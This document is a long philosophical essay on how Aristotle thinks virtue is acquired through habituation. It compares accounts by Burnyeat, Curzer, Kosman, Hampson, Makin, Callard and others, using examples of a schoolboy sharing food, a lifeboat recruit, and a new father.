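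Jimenez can accept that shame is not a virtue, since she calls it only a "proto-virtue" for people who are still learning. She thinks Aristotle criticises shame in Book IV because he is comparing it with virtue, and praises it in Book X because he is comparing it with something worse. The point about decisions is a further difficulty for her, because a person must *choose* an act for its own sake to act virtuously, and she agrees that shame does not depend on decision. Shame might make the boy feel that eating the whole sandwich would be disgraceful, but feeling this is not yet deciding to share because sharing is good.

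Shame also depends on whose opinion the learner cares about. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that someone with a proper sense of shame respects the opinion of people who seem decent, while a shameless person respects nobody's and a bashful person respects everyone's. Jimenez concludes that learners use some judgement in deciding whom to trust. The boy may care what his teacher thinks and ignore a classmate who calls him a fool for sharing. But he can only go by who seems decent to him. In a school where everyone looks down on children who sit with his friend, he might learn through shame to keep the sandwich.

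Singpurwalla agrees with Jimenez that learners have an inborn attraction to the noble, but doubts that shame is its source. On one standard account, noble acts are fitting or well proportioned, and reason seems more likely than shame to recognise this. Aristotle also says in Book IX that people who pursue the noble gratify the most authoritative part of themselves, which Singpurwalla takes to be reason. If shame attracts learners to the noble and reason attracts virtuous people to it, the two groups may enjoy different things, and the continuity problem returns.

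She suggests instead that learners start by wanting approval and wanting to deserve it. Wanting to deserve it makes them think about what really is praiseworthy. As they act on their answers, they come, through their developing reason, to appreciate noble acts for their own sake, until approval no longer matters to them. This fits the boy well. He wants his teacher to think him generous, he begins to wonder whether giving his friend only the crusts counts as generous, and so he has to consider how hungry his friend is. The account also explains why, as Jimenez rightly emphasises, wanting to deserve praise is a better starting point than wanting praise. It doesn't settle how early learners can use reason in this way, and Singpurwalla acknowledges that the gap remains if children can't recognise what is fitting until later.

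### Whether there has to be continuity

Liu questions whether the gap is a problem. People who can't ride a bicycle learn to, and nobody finds this paradoxical, even though few could explain exactly how. Jimenez warns against supposing that virtue arises out of nothing, but a child who doesn't yet care about the noble still has plenty of other desires and abilities. Liu also thinks MacIntyre had a practical aim. If candy gets a child to start playing chess and the child later comes to love the game, the method has worked, whether or not anyone can explain the change.

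According to Liu, Jimenez's own account doesn't fully explain how a learner becomes virtuous either. If learners can already enjoy noble acts for being noble, that is a lot to expect of a young child, and Jimenez doesn't explain how someone with no sense of shame acquires one. If learners are only slightly attracted to the noble, most of the change from learner to virtuous person still needs explaining.

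Liu is right that continuity is not an explanation. Someone can know that a seedling and an oak are continuous without knowing how trees grow. But people with practical aims may still need an explanation. Candy leads some children to love chess and others to cheat, and praise can produce either a generous child or a show-off. A parent who wants the better result needs to know what makes the difference, which is what Jimenez is trying to explain.

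### Hampson on the agent's own perspective

In *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, Hampson argues that requiring learners to have virtuous motives misrepresents how habituation works. In her view, what learners discover by doing virtuous acts can change their motives. She reads Aristotle as holding that learners gain something from the perspective of doing an act themselves that they do not gain from observing others do it.

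Suppose the boy has often seen adults praise his older sister for sharing her food, so he thinks of sharing as a way to get praise. When he shares his own sandwich, he has to notice how hungry his friend is and decide how much to give up. He then sees that he has cheered his friend up. He still gets the praise he wanted, but he has found another reason to share that he hadn't seen when watching his sister.

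This answer differs from the deflationary one because the boy changes through what he learns by acting, not through repetition. He could learn much of it in a single afternoon. The answer also differs from Jimenez's because the boy didn't need to care about the noble beforehand. In *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*, Hampson also argues against calling habituation non-rational. She says Aristotle describes it as a process of activity, which leaves room for it to develop many different mental abilities.

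Aristotle's claim that the right motive comes from doing virtuous acts fits Hampson's view at least as well as it fits the deflationary answer. A passage in Book IX also gives Hampson's view some support. Aristotle asks there why benefactors tend to love the people they help more than those people love them. Part of his answer is that the benefactor finds something noble in what he has done, while the recipient finds at most something useful. The boy and his friend may therefore see the half sandwich differently. But Aristotle is comparing the giver with the recipient, and someone watching from the next table might see what is noble in the act better than either.

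Hampson's view leaves it unclear why some people do virtuous acts for years and discover nothing. A businessman may give to a hospital every December to reduce his taxes and never think about the patients. His motive seems to be part of the reason, because it directs his attention to the tax rules. The boy could miss the discovery in the same way if he kept checking whether the teacher was watching.

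The learner's motive probably matters, though less than Jimenez claims. The boy doesn't have to share for the sake of the noble, but his reason for sharing must let him notice his friend. Wanting to deserve praise is better for this than wanting praise, because he can't tell whether he deserves it without looking at how his friend is doing. Fear might be the worst motive, since a frightened child watches the person who might punish him. This would explain why Aristotle ranks shame above fear even though he doesn't count shame as a virtue. On this view, the boy can also begin with almost no love of the noble, provided that sharing gives him something to notice and he can care about it once he does.

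## How practice changes what a person enjoys and notices

A boy who shares his sandwich may notice how hungry his friend is and start to care, but generosity involves more than this. Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, finds five components in Aristotle's description of virtuous people. They can identify which acts are virtuous, understand why those acts are virtuous, desire them for their own sake, reliably do them, and reliably have the right feelings.

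Consider a young woman who has just joined a volunteer lifeboat crew. Rough seas terrify her. She also likes to keep drinking at parties, even on nights when the crew may call her out. She has both courage and temperance to learn, and for courage the five components would look like this:

| Component | In the recruit's case | Apparent source in Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying virtuous acts | She can tell when to go out and when to turn back | Unclear |
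| Understanding why they are virtuous | She can explain what makes a rescue worth the risk | Teaching |
| Desiring them for their own sake | She wants to go because going is noble | Unclear |
| Reliably doing them | She goes whenever she should | Repeatedly doing virtuous acts |
| Reliably having the right feelings | She is as afraid as the danger warrants | Music |

The last column follows Curzer, who finds it easy to see how doing brave acts makes people more likely to repeat them, but harder to see how people learn to identify such acts or come to want them for their own sake.

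Cagnoli Fiecconi (2016), in *Harmonia, Melos and Rhythmos*, explains that for Aristotle fine melodies and rhythms resemble the movements that make up fine actions, so people who learn to recognise and enjoy fine music are also learning to recognise and enjoy fine actions. But a recruit who loves stirring music could still panic in a storm, so music alone does not explain how people come to have the right feelings.

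### Burnyeat on learning by enjoyment

In Book I, chapter 4, Aristotle says that people need good habits before they can profit from lectures on ethics. They start from "the that" (*to hoti*), and if it is clear enough to them, they don't yet need "the because" (*to dioti*). Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, takes "the that" to be knowledge of which acts are noble or just, and "the because" to be an understanding of why they are. The recruit has "the that" if she knows that it is noble to go out tonight to a yacht taking on water. Knowing a rule that crews should always go out would not be enough, because it might be foolish to risk four lives for an empty boat.

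Burnyeat agrees that learners need other people to tell them which acts are noble, but he thinks they also have to do the acts. Aristotle says in Book I, chapter 7, that people grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception and some by "a certain habituation", and Burnyeat concludes that habituation is a way of finding things out. The crew tells the recruit that going out to the yacht is noble and takes her along, and by going she discovers they were right.

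To explain how she could discover this, Burnyeat appeals to pleasure. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Virtuous people choose brave acts for what they are, which is brave and therefore noble.
2. To enjoy a brave act properly is to enjoy it for this same reason.
3. So someone who has learned to enjoy brave acts properly has learned that they are worth doing for their own sake.
4. People learn to enjoy such acts by doing them, which takes time.

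Skiing is one of his comparisons. Someone can hear from friends that skiing is fun, but has to ski to find out.

If Burnyeat is right, practice gives the recruit both a desire to do brave acts for their own sake and knowledge that they are noble. The knowledge is surprising. Smith (1988) points out in *Moral and Scientific Education in Aristotle* that habituation works on an irrational part of the soul, so one might expect it to produce no knowledge.

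Burnyeat credits Aristotle's lectures, not practice, with supplying "the because" to an audience that already wants and enjoys virtuous action. He says these people come to understand better what they should do and why, and that this understanding gives them a new and more reflective motive for doing it.

### Whether virtuous acts are pleasant

Curzer objects that learners mostly don't enjoy virtuous acts, because their feelings are still wrong. Standing firm is unpleasant for someone who is too frightened, and giving money away is unpleasant for someone who loves it too much. Aristotle says in Book X that things stop being painful once people are used to them, but Curzer notes that they don't necessarily become pleasant.

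He also rejects the comparison with sports and games. Most people enjoy skiing once they can do it, so practice is enough to make it fun. Virtuous acts are different, because a continent person can refuse a drink perfectly well and still not enjoy refusing it.

According to Curzer, even virtuous people often find virtuous acts painful, such as justly punishing their own child or listening politely to a boring person. Aristotle concedes in his discussion of courage in Book III that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except insofar as it achieves its end. A rescue crew that searches all night and finds nobody has acted as bravely as one that brings back survivors, but has much less to enjoy.

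These points are strong objections to Burnyeat's view when it is applied to danger. The recruit will probably be cold, seasick and frightened throughout her first rescue. Even in Book II, where Aristotle treats pleasure as a sign of character, he requires only that a brave person delight in facing danger "or at least" not be pained by it.

Curzer's argument is weaker when applied to drinking. He says that temperate people feel moderate pain when they have to go without certain pleasures, but Aristotle says they feel either no such pain or only a moderate amount. After a few months the recruit may well enjoy stopping at one glass. But she might only be enjoying the lack of a hangover, which would not teach her that temperance is noble.

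Curzer also finds a circularity in Burnyeat's account. If people enjoy a brave act properly only when they have chosen it for its own sake, the enjoyment comes too late to explain why they choose it that way. Burnyeat's partial answer is that learners begin on trust. The recruit doesn't have to value rescues for their own sake when she first goes out, because the crew has told her they are noble, which gives her some idea of what to look for.

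Her pleasure also doesn't have to outweigh her pain, though Curzer assumes it must. She could hate most of the night but, when the people from the yacht climb aboard, be glad she came. Being glad to have done something is less than enjoying it, but it might be enough to show her that it was worth doing.

### Progress through pain

On Curzer's own view, what makes people better is mostly the pain they feel about acting badly. He combines scattered remarks in Aristotle into a series of stages, and he admits that this is somewhat speculative. Applied to the recruit's drinking, the stages would be:

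1. **Fear of punishment.** She turns up drunk for a call-out, and the coxswain, who commands the boat, suspends her. From then on she stays sober when on call, but only to avoid another suspension.
2. **Shame.** She internalises the punishment and would now be ashamed to turn up drunk even if nobody found out. She wants to act well for its own sake but doesn't always know how. When a friend convinces her that three glasses the night before a call-out was already too many, she is ashamed and learns something about temperance.
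3. **Regret about acts.** She now knows when to stop but often doesn't, so she is incontinent. She hates regretting it the next morning, and this leads her to refuse more and more reliably, until she is continent.
4. **Regret about feelings.** She refuses the glass but regrets wanting it, and eventually the desire goes away.
5. **Teaching.** Someone explains to her why temperate acts are virtuous.

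The third stage is the most convincing. Aristotle thinks that incontinent people, unlike vicious ones, can recover. He doesn't quite say that their regret cures them, but it could plausibly help.

The fourth stage is harder to believe, because regretting a desire usually doesn't remove it. Someone on a diet can spend years regretting their desire for cake. The second stage has the continuity problem again, because nothing explains how fear of suspension turns into a concern for acting well. Curzer can't appeal to regret here, since people regret acting badly only if they already care about acting well. This circularity is very similar to the circle he finds in Burnyeat.

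Pain also works less well for teaching courage. Suppose the recruit freezes during a rescue and doesn't throw a line to a man in the water. Her regret might make her throw it next time, but it might also make her dread the next call-out or leave the crew. If she is ashamed of having been afraid at all, she may learn to hide her fear, although Aristotle thinks a brave person is afraid of the right things. Pain therefore seems to explain how people correct their mistakes and become reliable much better than it explains how they come to love what is noble or to feel as they should.

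### Kosman on acting and feeling

Kosman (1980), in *Being Properly Affected*, examines how people come to feel as they should. A recruit doesn't choose to be frightened of the sea, yet courage involves choice and also governs what she feels. It is therefore puzzling how people's choices could give them a settled tendency to have feelings they don't choose.

The commentator Harold Joachim avoided the problem by treating a virtue as a settled attitude towards one's feelings, which shows in how one acts on them. On this view the recruit could be courageous while completely terrified, as long as she handled her terror well. Kosman replies that Aristotle's example is about the feeling itself, since Aristotle says a person who gets angry too violently or too weakly is badly disposed towards anger. Joachim's reading would also make it hard to tell a virtuous person from a continent one.

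Kosman's solution starts from the fact that certain acts naturally go with certain feelings. Frightened people run away, angry people strike out, and people who desire something reach for it. We cannot control or practise feelings. As Kosman puts it, people can simulate an action but can only pretend to have a feeling. But we can control our acts, so a learner can find out what she ought to feel and act in the way that goes with that feeling. This helps to bring the feeling on, and after enough repetition it comes by itself.

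This is plausible for danger. A confident person in a storm would check the ropes methodically and speak in a level voice, and if the recruit makes herself do the same, she may well become calmer. It is less plausible for the drink. Leaving a glass alone doesn't express a lack of desire for it, since a continent person who badly wants the drink leaves it alone too. Staring at a full glass might even make the recruit want it more.

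Curzer treats continent people as counterexamples to Kosman because they regularly act well without feeling as they should. They show that acting well isn't enough to change a person's feelings, but not that it never helps. Kosman says only that the right feelings come eventually, and Curzer thinks some continent people later acquire them.

Kosman himself has doubts about the solution. He had hoped to show that people in a sense choose their feelings, because they choose the acts that form their character. But Aristotle thinks that a decision in the full sense requires a settled character, which a learner doesn't yet have. The recruit's early acts are voluntary without being full decisions, so it doesn't follow that she has chosen the courage they produce. This is a problem for the claim that virtue is chosen, but acting calmly could still make a frightened person calmer.

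### Imitating someone better

Kosman describes learners as impersonating a virtuous person until they become one. Fossheim's *Habituation as Mimesis* (2006) also links habituation with imitation (*mimesis*). In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), Hampson explains in detail how imitation could change someone. Her essay summarises an argument from her 2019 article *Imitating Virtue*.

Hampson acknowledges that Aristotle never says people become virtuous by imitation, so her evidence is indirect. Aristotle says in the *Poetics* that humans learn at first by imitating, and he compares acquiring virtue with acquiring skills, which people often learn by copying someone more advanced.

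The kind of imitation Hampson describes involves more than copying what someone does. Learners pay attention to how the person they admire acts, work out what acting like that would mean in their own lives, and try to see the situation as that person sees it. She compares the difference between copying and this kind of imitation to the difference between a mime artist and a method actor.

If the recruit copies only the coxswain's outward behaviour, she learns that he turned back on Tuesday and drank nothing on Friday. By trying to see what he saw, she also learns that he turned back because the waves were breaking right across the harbour mouth, and didn't drink because he was on call. She can then work out what to do on a night unlike either. Hampson suggests that over time this way of seeing becomes the learner's own.

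Imitation could therefore explain how people learn to identify virtuous acts, which practice alone seemed unable to explain. Hampson thinks it also explains their motivation, because several of Aristotle's remarks suggest that seeing an act as noble is enough to make a person want to do it. This is less certain, because the incontinent guest at a dinner seems to see that refusing a drink is right and drinks anyway. Aristotle might reply that passion prevents him from seeing it properly at the time.

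A learner who isn't yet virtuous may not know what a virtuous person sees. Hampson answers that other people can direct the learner's attention, as the coxswain does when he points at the harbour mouth. In *Entangled phronesis and the four causes of emulation*, Henderson (2023) goes further and proposes that immature learners share in a role model's practical wisdom. This might explain how a novice can act well in a situation she couldn't have judged by herself.

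*Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue* (2017) rejects using a virtuous person as a direct model. It recommends trying to understand the abilities that support practical wisdom, such as self-reflection and an empathic grasp of what moves other people. One reason to agree is that the mean is relative to the person, so a risk right for a coxswain with twenty years at sea might be rash for a novice. But this is mainly an objection to copying someone's acts, and Hampson already asks learners to adapt what they see to their own situation.

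A harder problem for her is that people can imitate others for their own purposes. *Blurring the Lines between Imitation and Emulation in Moral Development* discusses two autobiographical novels by the French writer Édouard Louis, whose main character, Eddy, deliberately adopts the behaviour of friends and teachers to pursue his own goals. The recruit could likewise study the coxswain closely because she wants his job. She might learn to judge the sea as well as he does without coming to care more about the people in it.

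### Experience of particular cases

The coxswain also sees things that nobody could see on a first trip, however good their character. Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that Aristotle attributes this ability to experience (*empeiria*), which he distinguishes from good habits.

One piece of evidence comes from Book I, chapter 3, where Aristotle explains why young people get little out of lectures on ethics. He says that they have no experience of the actions of life and, *further*, that they follow their passions. Jimenez takes these to be two separate failings. Experience comes with time, but people can go on living by passion at any age.

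Her best evidence is Aristotle's comparison of two kinds of soldier. Professional soldiers have seen many false alarms, so they stay calm when others panic, and they know how to use their weapons. But they are the first to run when they are outnumbered and the danger is real. Shame keeps the citizen soldiers in line, and though they may have little experience, they died at their posts at the temple of Hermes. Experience and good habits must therefore be different things, since the professionals have experience without good habits and the citizens have good habits without much experience.

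Aristotle says in the *Posterior Analytics* that many memories of the same thing make up a single experience. After forty call-outs, the recruit has seen a certain pattern of waves so often that she no longer has to work out what it means. Aristotle's clearest account of how practice trains perception is in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he advises listening to experienced and older people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has given them an "eye" to see correctly.

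It also adds to Burnyeat's account of "the that". Burnyeat says that people first learn what is noble by doing noble acts, not by experience. But in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that experienced people are the ones who know "the that" without knowing why. Some commentators have concluded that habituation and experience are the same thing. Jimenez argues instead that ethics has more than one kind of starting point. The recruit learns from good habits that strangers are worth a serious risk, and from experience that this particular sea will sink the boat. She needs to know both to decide well.

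The drinking example shows even more clearly that experience isn't enough. A heavy drinker has as much experience of alcohol as anyone, and may know exactly how much he can drink before people notice. But experience can make a learner believe what she previously only repeated. Aristotle says young people talk about such subjects without conviction. The recruit could always have said that wine slows a person's reactions, but she might believe it only when, after drinking, she fumbles a knot she has tied a hundred times.

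Experience is also useful only if new situations resemble old ones. Curzer (2023) argues that contemporary society changes so quickly and unpredictably that habituation no longer works very well or very often. His point probably applies more to virtues that depend on customs and institutions than to those concerned with storms or wine, which have changed little since Aristotle's time.

### Combining the explanations

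Most of these explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of a virtue. Imitation and experience explain how the recruit learns to identify brave and temperate acts, and Burnyeat explains how she comes to want to do them. Pain explains why she becomes more reliable. She still needs teaching and reflection to fully understand why the acts are virtuous.

Burnyeat and Curzer disagree about whether learners are driven by pleasure or by pain, but each may be right about a different stage of learning. Fear of the coxswain could keep the recruit sober at first, and trust in him could get her into the boat. But she has to find the rescues worthwhile before she can regret having frozen during one. Until then she would only be embarrassed. So something like the discovery Burnyeat describes has to come before the regret Curzer relies on.

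The right feelings are the hardest component to explain, and the explanation may differ for courage and temperance. Experience can reduce fear by showing the recruit that a loud wave is harmless, and acting calmly can reduce it further, but knowing more about wine doesn't make it taste worse. Burnyeat's suggestion that virtuous people find nothing as pleasant as the virtuous act itself may best explain how the desire for drink changes. If the recruit comes to love being ready to go out, a third glass could lose its appeal because it would spoil something she enjoys more. Or she might always want it a little, in which case she would be continent and fairly happy about it.

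Practice can also make a person worse, just as playing the harp badly makes a bad harpist. Someone who joined a lifeboat crew that drank while on call and laughed at caution could learn to enjoy the risks and to copy a reckless coxswain.

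## How an adult can aim at a virtue they do not yet understand

New parents are often on their own, unlike a lifeboat recruit, who has a coxswain beside her. For example, a man with a three-week-old daughter, his first child, already wants to be a good father, so he doesn't have the problem of the schoolboy who shares only to win praise. But he can't say in any detail what being a good father involves. At three in the morning, when his daughter has been crying for an hour, he decides to give her more milk.

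The father also knows that he is a beginner, which a small child learning to share rarely thinks about. This makes Aristotle's puzzle harder in one way, because he is trying to do something well while knowing that he doesn't yet know how.

### Whether Aristotle allows adults to practise

*Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?* (Sanderse, 2018) argues that Aristotle did not limit habituation to children. Some philosophers of education treat habituation as a method for children because Aristotle puts so much weight on early habits, and Sanderse finds this assumption in Joel Kupperman, Ben Spiecker and Nancy Sherman. In Book X, chapter 9, however, Aristotle says that adults must practise what they learned in youth and confirm it by habit. The people in Book II who become just or unjust through their dealings with others also seem to be responsible adults.

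The Book X passage is the clearer evidence, but it is about maintaining good habits rather than acquiring new ones. Sanderse accepts this limit, concluding that habituation in adulthood is particularly useful to people who are already fairly virtuous. Aristotle expects less of adults who never formed good habits and obey the law only from fear, though some gradually come to share its judgements and can then start to work on their own characters. Many adults are between these two groups, and both they and other people shape their characters.

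The father may already be patient with his colleagues and generous to his friends. Aristotle doesn't list any virtue special to parents, so it is unclear whether the father needs a new virtue or only has to extend the ones he has. In the unpublished paper *Aristotelian Habits*, Makin (2013) thinks that people do acquire parental virtues, and that the obvious way is by being parents. He compares new parents to people who see a military draft coming and realise they will soon need more courage than their lives have required so far. Those people can build on the smaller trials they have been through. New parents have something to build on too, though the break with their earlier lives is greater.

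Makin admits that learning a virtue so late and so reflectively may seem un-Aristotelian, but replies that he would start to lose philosophical interest in Aristotle's account if it couldn't cover such cases. That gives a reason to extend the account, but doesn't show that Aristotle would have extended it. Still, the extension is small if, as Aristotle says, adults can strengthen or weaken their habits by how they act.

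### Knowing that one will not do it well

Makin argues that if practice is to produce virtue, two claims about it must both be true, and they conflict. Applied to the father, they are:

- **The limit on decisions.** If he knows that in giving the milk he will not be parenting well, then giving it cannot express a decision to parent.
- **The need for practice.** To acquire the parental virtues, he must often act on decisions to parent while knowing that he will not succeed in parenting well.

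The limit on decisions comes from Aristotle's view that people deliberate, and so decide, only about what their own efforts might achieve. Makin gives the example of a general who wants to win a battle and can order the troops on his left to advance, retreat or stay where they are. If he orders an advance because he has worked out it is the best way to win, the order expresses a decision to command well. But if he knows an advance will lose the battle, he can't have reached the order that way. He might still give it, perhaps because the king insists, but it would not express a decision to command well.

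The father seems to be in a similar position. An experienced mother would consider how the cry sounds and when the baby last fed, and would give each fact the right weight. The father can't do this yet. He may give the same amount of milk as she would, but he knows he hasn't chosen it with her understanding. For Makin, parenting well includes choosing as an expert would, because the value of a virtuous act doesn't lie only in its result.

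He argues that practice is necessary because people fail to learn some things by following instructions. An apprentice builder who always mixes mortar in a manual's proportions will not learn why a heavier roof needs a different mix. Someone who reproduces chess openings to impress a teacher will not learn to play chess, which requires making moves in order to win. At some stage the father has to put down the childcare book and work out for himself what his daughter needs. He knows he isn't an expert, so he knows he will do this less well than one would.

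If both claims are true, the father can become a good parent only by making decisions that his own self-knowledge rules out.

### The self-blind novice

Makin keeps both claims and concludes that the father must not think about being a novice while he acts. If he asks whether giving the milk expresses a decision to parent well, he will have to answer that it doesn't. But as long as he doesn't ask, he can act on a decision and learn from doing so. Makin calls this the "self-blind novice response".

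Makin compares it to a way of dealing with scepticism. People find out an apple's colour by looking at it in good light. Someone who starts to wonder whether she is a brain in a vat can no longer learn the colour that way, so she should not dwell on such doubts while she looks. Makin insists that the father's difficulty isn't a lack of confidence, because the two claims would conflict however confident he felt. His case therefore differs from that of a student in an exam, who may lose confidence by wondering where each answer came from.

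Makin thinks that most people, who are still improving, should not assess themselves as they act. He finds some support for this in Aristotle's account of magnanimity (*megalopsychia*), the virtue of people who have the greatest virtue and know it. These people could ask whether they were acting well and truthfully say yes, but they are rare. However, Aristotle also criticises vain and unduly humble people for not knowing themselves, and Makin agrees that ordinarily virtuous people should recognise that there are greater lives than theirs. So they can be blind to themselves only temporarily.

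Even briefly forgetting one's inexperience could be harmful. Suppose the father notices that his daughter feels hot. An experienced parent might be able to tell whether this is serious, but he can't, so he should ring a nurse. If he put his inexperience out of his mind, he would lose his best reason for calling. In Book II, chapter 9, Aristotle advises people to find out which errors they are prone to and pull themselves the other way, as people do when they straighten warped wood.

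Sanderse, drawing on Sherman, describes practice as a series of attempts in which people reflect after each one on what went wrong and adjust the next. Makin could accept this because the reflection comes between attempts, so his view allows the father to think over the night at breakfast. But it doesn't help with the phone call, because there the father has to take into account that he is a beginner when deciding what to do.

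The comparison with scepticism is also imperfect. Someone looking at an apple is presumably not a brain in a vat, so she ignores only a doubt. The father really is a novice, and he still knows this when he isn't thinking about it, just as people know their phone numbers while asleep. Makin therefore has to say that only knowledge a person has in mind can rule out a decision. This may be true, but it doesn't make self-blindness attractive, because a general who briefly forgot that an advance would fail could decide to advance and lose the battle.

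A better response is to deny that the limit on decisions applies to the father. Unlike the general, who knows that the advance will fail, the father knows only that he is choosing the milk without an expert's understanding. He is trying to comfort his daughter, which may well be within his power, so he can deliberate about how to do it.

Makin considers a similar objection, that novices may only need to do the acts an expert would decide on, without deciding as an expert does. He replies that this would leave it a mystery how acts that express no decision could turn someone into a person who makes good decisions. Aristotle says that states of character arise from similar activities. Makin admits he isn't confident about this reply.

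The mystery is smaller if the father's decisions are real but poor. Makin himself notes that continent people act on their decisions, although they aren't yet virtuous. If people can make real decisions before they have the virtue, the father can too, and making poor decisions seems similar enough to making good ones to count as practice.

### Creating a self with new values

The father still has to aim at something he doesn't fully understand. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) tries to explain how people can do this. She uses "aspiration" to mean working to acquire a new value that one still only partly understands.

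She begins with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argues that nobody can be morally responsible. Suppose that before his daughter was born the man cared about his work and his marriage but had no interest in children. Ten years later he values raising her for its own sake. There seem to be only two ways this could have happened:

1. His new value followed from his old ones. Perhaps he wanted a happy marriage and worked out that this required him to care about raising a child. In that case he hasn't created a new self, because his new value was already contained in the old one.
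2. His new value didn't follow from his old ones. In that case it came from luck or from outside influence. He changed, but he didn't change himself.

Callard argues that endorsing a new value is not enough to create it, because judging that one ought to value something is not the same as valuing it. A man can be convinced that he should care about babies and still be bored by them.

Or perhaps he cultivated the value, as someone who cares about health might join a gym to learn to like exercise. Callard agrees that people do this, but it works only because they already value something that gives them a reason to change. The same dilemma then arises about how they came to value health, and going further back only leads to younger selves who were less able to create anything.

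Callard's solution is to deny that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. The father looks up to the parent he hopes to become and judges what he does now by that person's understanding. The earlier self's effort to live up to the later one connects them. The later self can still have a new value, because the earlier self's values didn't have to imply it.

The desires and beliefs the father has tonight can explain why he gets out of bed, so Callard says that the future isn't causing the past. His later understanding determines only whether those desires and beliefs were on the right track.

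Callard calls the reasons that aspirants act on "proleptic", meaning they anticipate something the person doesn't yet fully grasp. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) discusses her example of a student who takes a music class and promises herself chocolate for listening a bit longer. The student wants a good grade, but unlike someone who cares only about grades, she would reject any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music. According to Callard, part of the student's reason appeals to the person she is now, and part reflects the person she is trying to be. Similarly, the father might get up both because it is his turn and because he suspects that these nights are worth something he can't yet see.

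He has some basis for this suspicion. Callard says that people can't understand what raising a child will be worth to them until they become parents, and other philosophers call parenthood a transformative experience for much the same reason. But Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains that on Callard's view people approach parenthood gradually, by spending time with other people's children and imagining having their own. This gives them an idea of what is good about it, which they know is rough.

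### Comparing the two answers

Makin thinks the father must forget that he is a beginner while he feeds his daughter. Callard thinks aspirants watch their own progress and, because they can't tell whether they are doing well, rely on other people's assessments. On her view, the father rings the nurse because he knows he is a beginner.

The father has to learn to see what the nurse sees, and to rely on her less as he does. Callard compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces a helper's support with her own balance. Patients rely on a doctor differently, because they know that they want to be cured and can leave the medical knowledge to somebody else.

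Her account also gives a reason to reject the limit on decisions. She holds that an aspirant's acts make sense only as parts of a longer effort, which can be fully justified only once it is over. The father can therefore aim at parenting well tonight even though he knows he won't fully manage it for years.

But Callard concedes that attending to oneself can take attention away from others. When someone trying to become kind acts unkindly, they may be too worried about their own progress to fully appreciate the suffering they have caused. A father wondering what sort of father he is may not notice that his daughter has turned her head away from the bottle. Callard accepts that aspirants are more self-oriented than they should be, and she thinks this is partly why they don't yet fully have the virtue.

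Makin and Callard both see a problem in thinking about oneself while acting. Makin thinks it makes the right kind of decision impossible, while Callard thinks it makes the person respond less well. Callard's milder view is more plausible, since parents can feed their babies while worrying about whether they are doing it properly. The father should probably use his knowledge that he is a beginner when he decides whether to get help, and otherwise pay attention to his daughter.

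### Whether aspiration needs its own kind of reason

*Aspiration*, a favourable review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains why she thinks she needs proleptic reasons. On the usual philosophical account, people act rationally when they try to satisfy desires they already have. But someone trying to acquire a desire seems to lack the desire that would explain the effort.

Katsafanas doubts there is anything special to explain. He once detested running but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. He made himself run, found that it became easier, and began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. Throughout, he had ordinary reasons to run, and only their balance changed. Similarly, the father can get up at first because his daughter is hungry and his wife is exhausted, and later because he has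 come to enjoy the time with her.

Callard could answer that the runner, like the person in her gym example, was cultivating himself rather than aspiring, because he already valued being outdoors and clearing his mind.

Two of Katsafanas's other objections are harder for her to answer. He points out that ordinary reasons often combine in ways that don't simply add up. A skilled athlete wants to win, but only against opponents who might beat him, and nobody thinks this requires a special kind of reason. He also says that people understand most of their goals only partly. For example, someone arguing with a friend about who is at fault may not realize they are arguing out of jealousy.

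The father can say that he admires how his mother raised him and wants to understand what she found worthwhile in it. This is an ordinary reason, and he can have it without knowing the answer. Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to learn from, as the father has his mother.

Proleptic reasons therefore may not be a separate kind of reason. But these objections mostly don't affect Callard's point about the standard. The father's admiration for his mother explains why he tries, but he makes mistakes by the standard of an understanding he doesn't have yet.

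Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. This may be true of the music student, who pinches herself to stay awake during a symphony, but it is less true of a father who loves his daughter before he is any good at looking after her.

Thomason asks how people can tell whether they are aspiring or pretending. Someone at a yoga class may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does. New parents may have the same trouble, since other people expect them to be delighted. Thomason also suspects that many people change without aspiring to. Someone might start getting up early because it is the only time she can exercise, and later be surprised to find that she has become a morning person. Many people may become good parents this way. If so, Callard's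 account covers fewer people than it seems to, though it could still be right about those who deliberately try to change.

### Which later self to trust

It is harder to explain why a later self should have any authority. Suppose the father gradually becomes cold and strict. When his daughter is ten, he looks back on the nights he comforted her and thinks he was weak. His later self approves of how he has turned out, but would be a bad standard for what he should do tonight.

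According to Thomason, Callard holds that people can aspire only to something good, so a would-be gangster is merely ambitious. Thomason worries that this takes too moral a view of what is good. She asks whether the band Motörhead could aspire to be, as its singer put it, "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world".

The restriction excludes the cold father if coldness is a fault in a parent. But it excludes him because he is wrong about what is good in raising a child, which suggests that the value itself is the standard and the later self matters only because it has grasped that value. Callard rejects this suggestion, arguing that pinching oneself awake counts as a response to the value of music only because it is a step towards really appreciating music, so we still need the later self to make sense of the earlier one.

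This explains what the father's clumsy efforts are for, but it doesn't help him decide which of two possible later selves to trust. He can see whether his daughter settles, but a cold father could also get a baby to settle. He can also ask people who have raised children, though whom he asks will depend on what he already thinks a good parent is like.

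## Second nature, and whether virtue needs a history

A new father may hope that looking after his daughter will one day become second nature. A second nature is an acquired way of seeing, feeling and acting that is as steady as an inborn one. People who have it no longer struggle to do what they should or need to remind themselves what that is.

The idea of second nature goes back to Book 7, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that people who became incontinent through habit are easier to cure than those who are incontinent by nature, because habit is easier to change than nature. But even habit is hard to change, he adds, because it is like nature. He quotes the poet Evenus, who says that habit is long practice and "becomes men's nature in the end".

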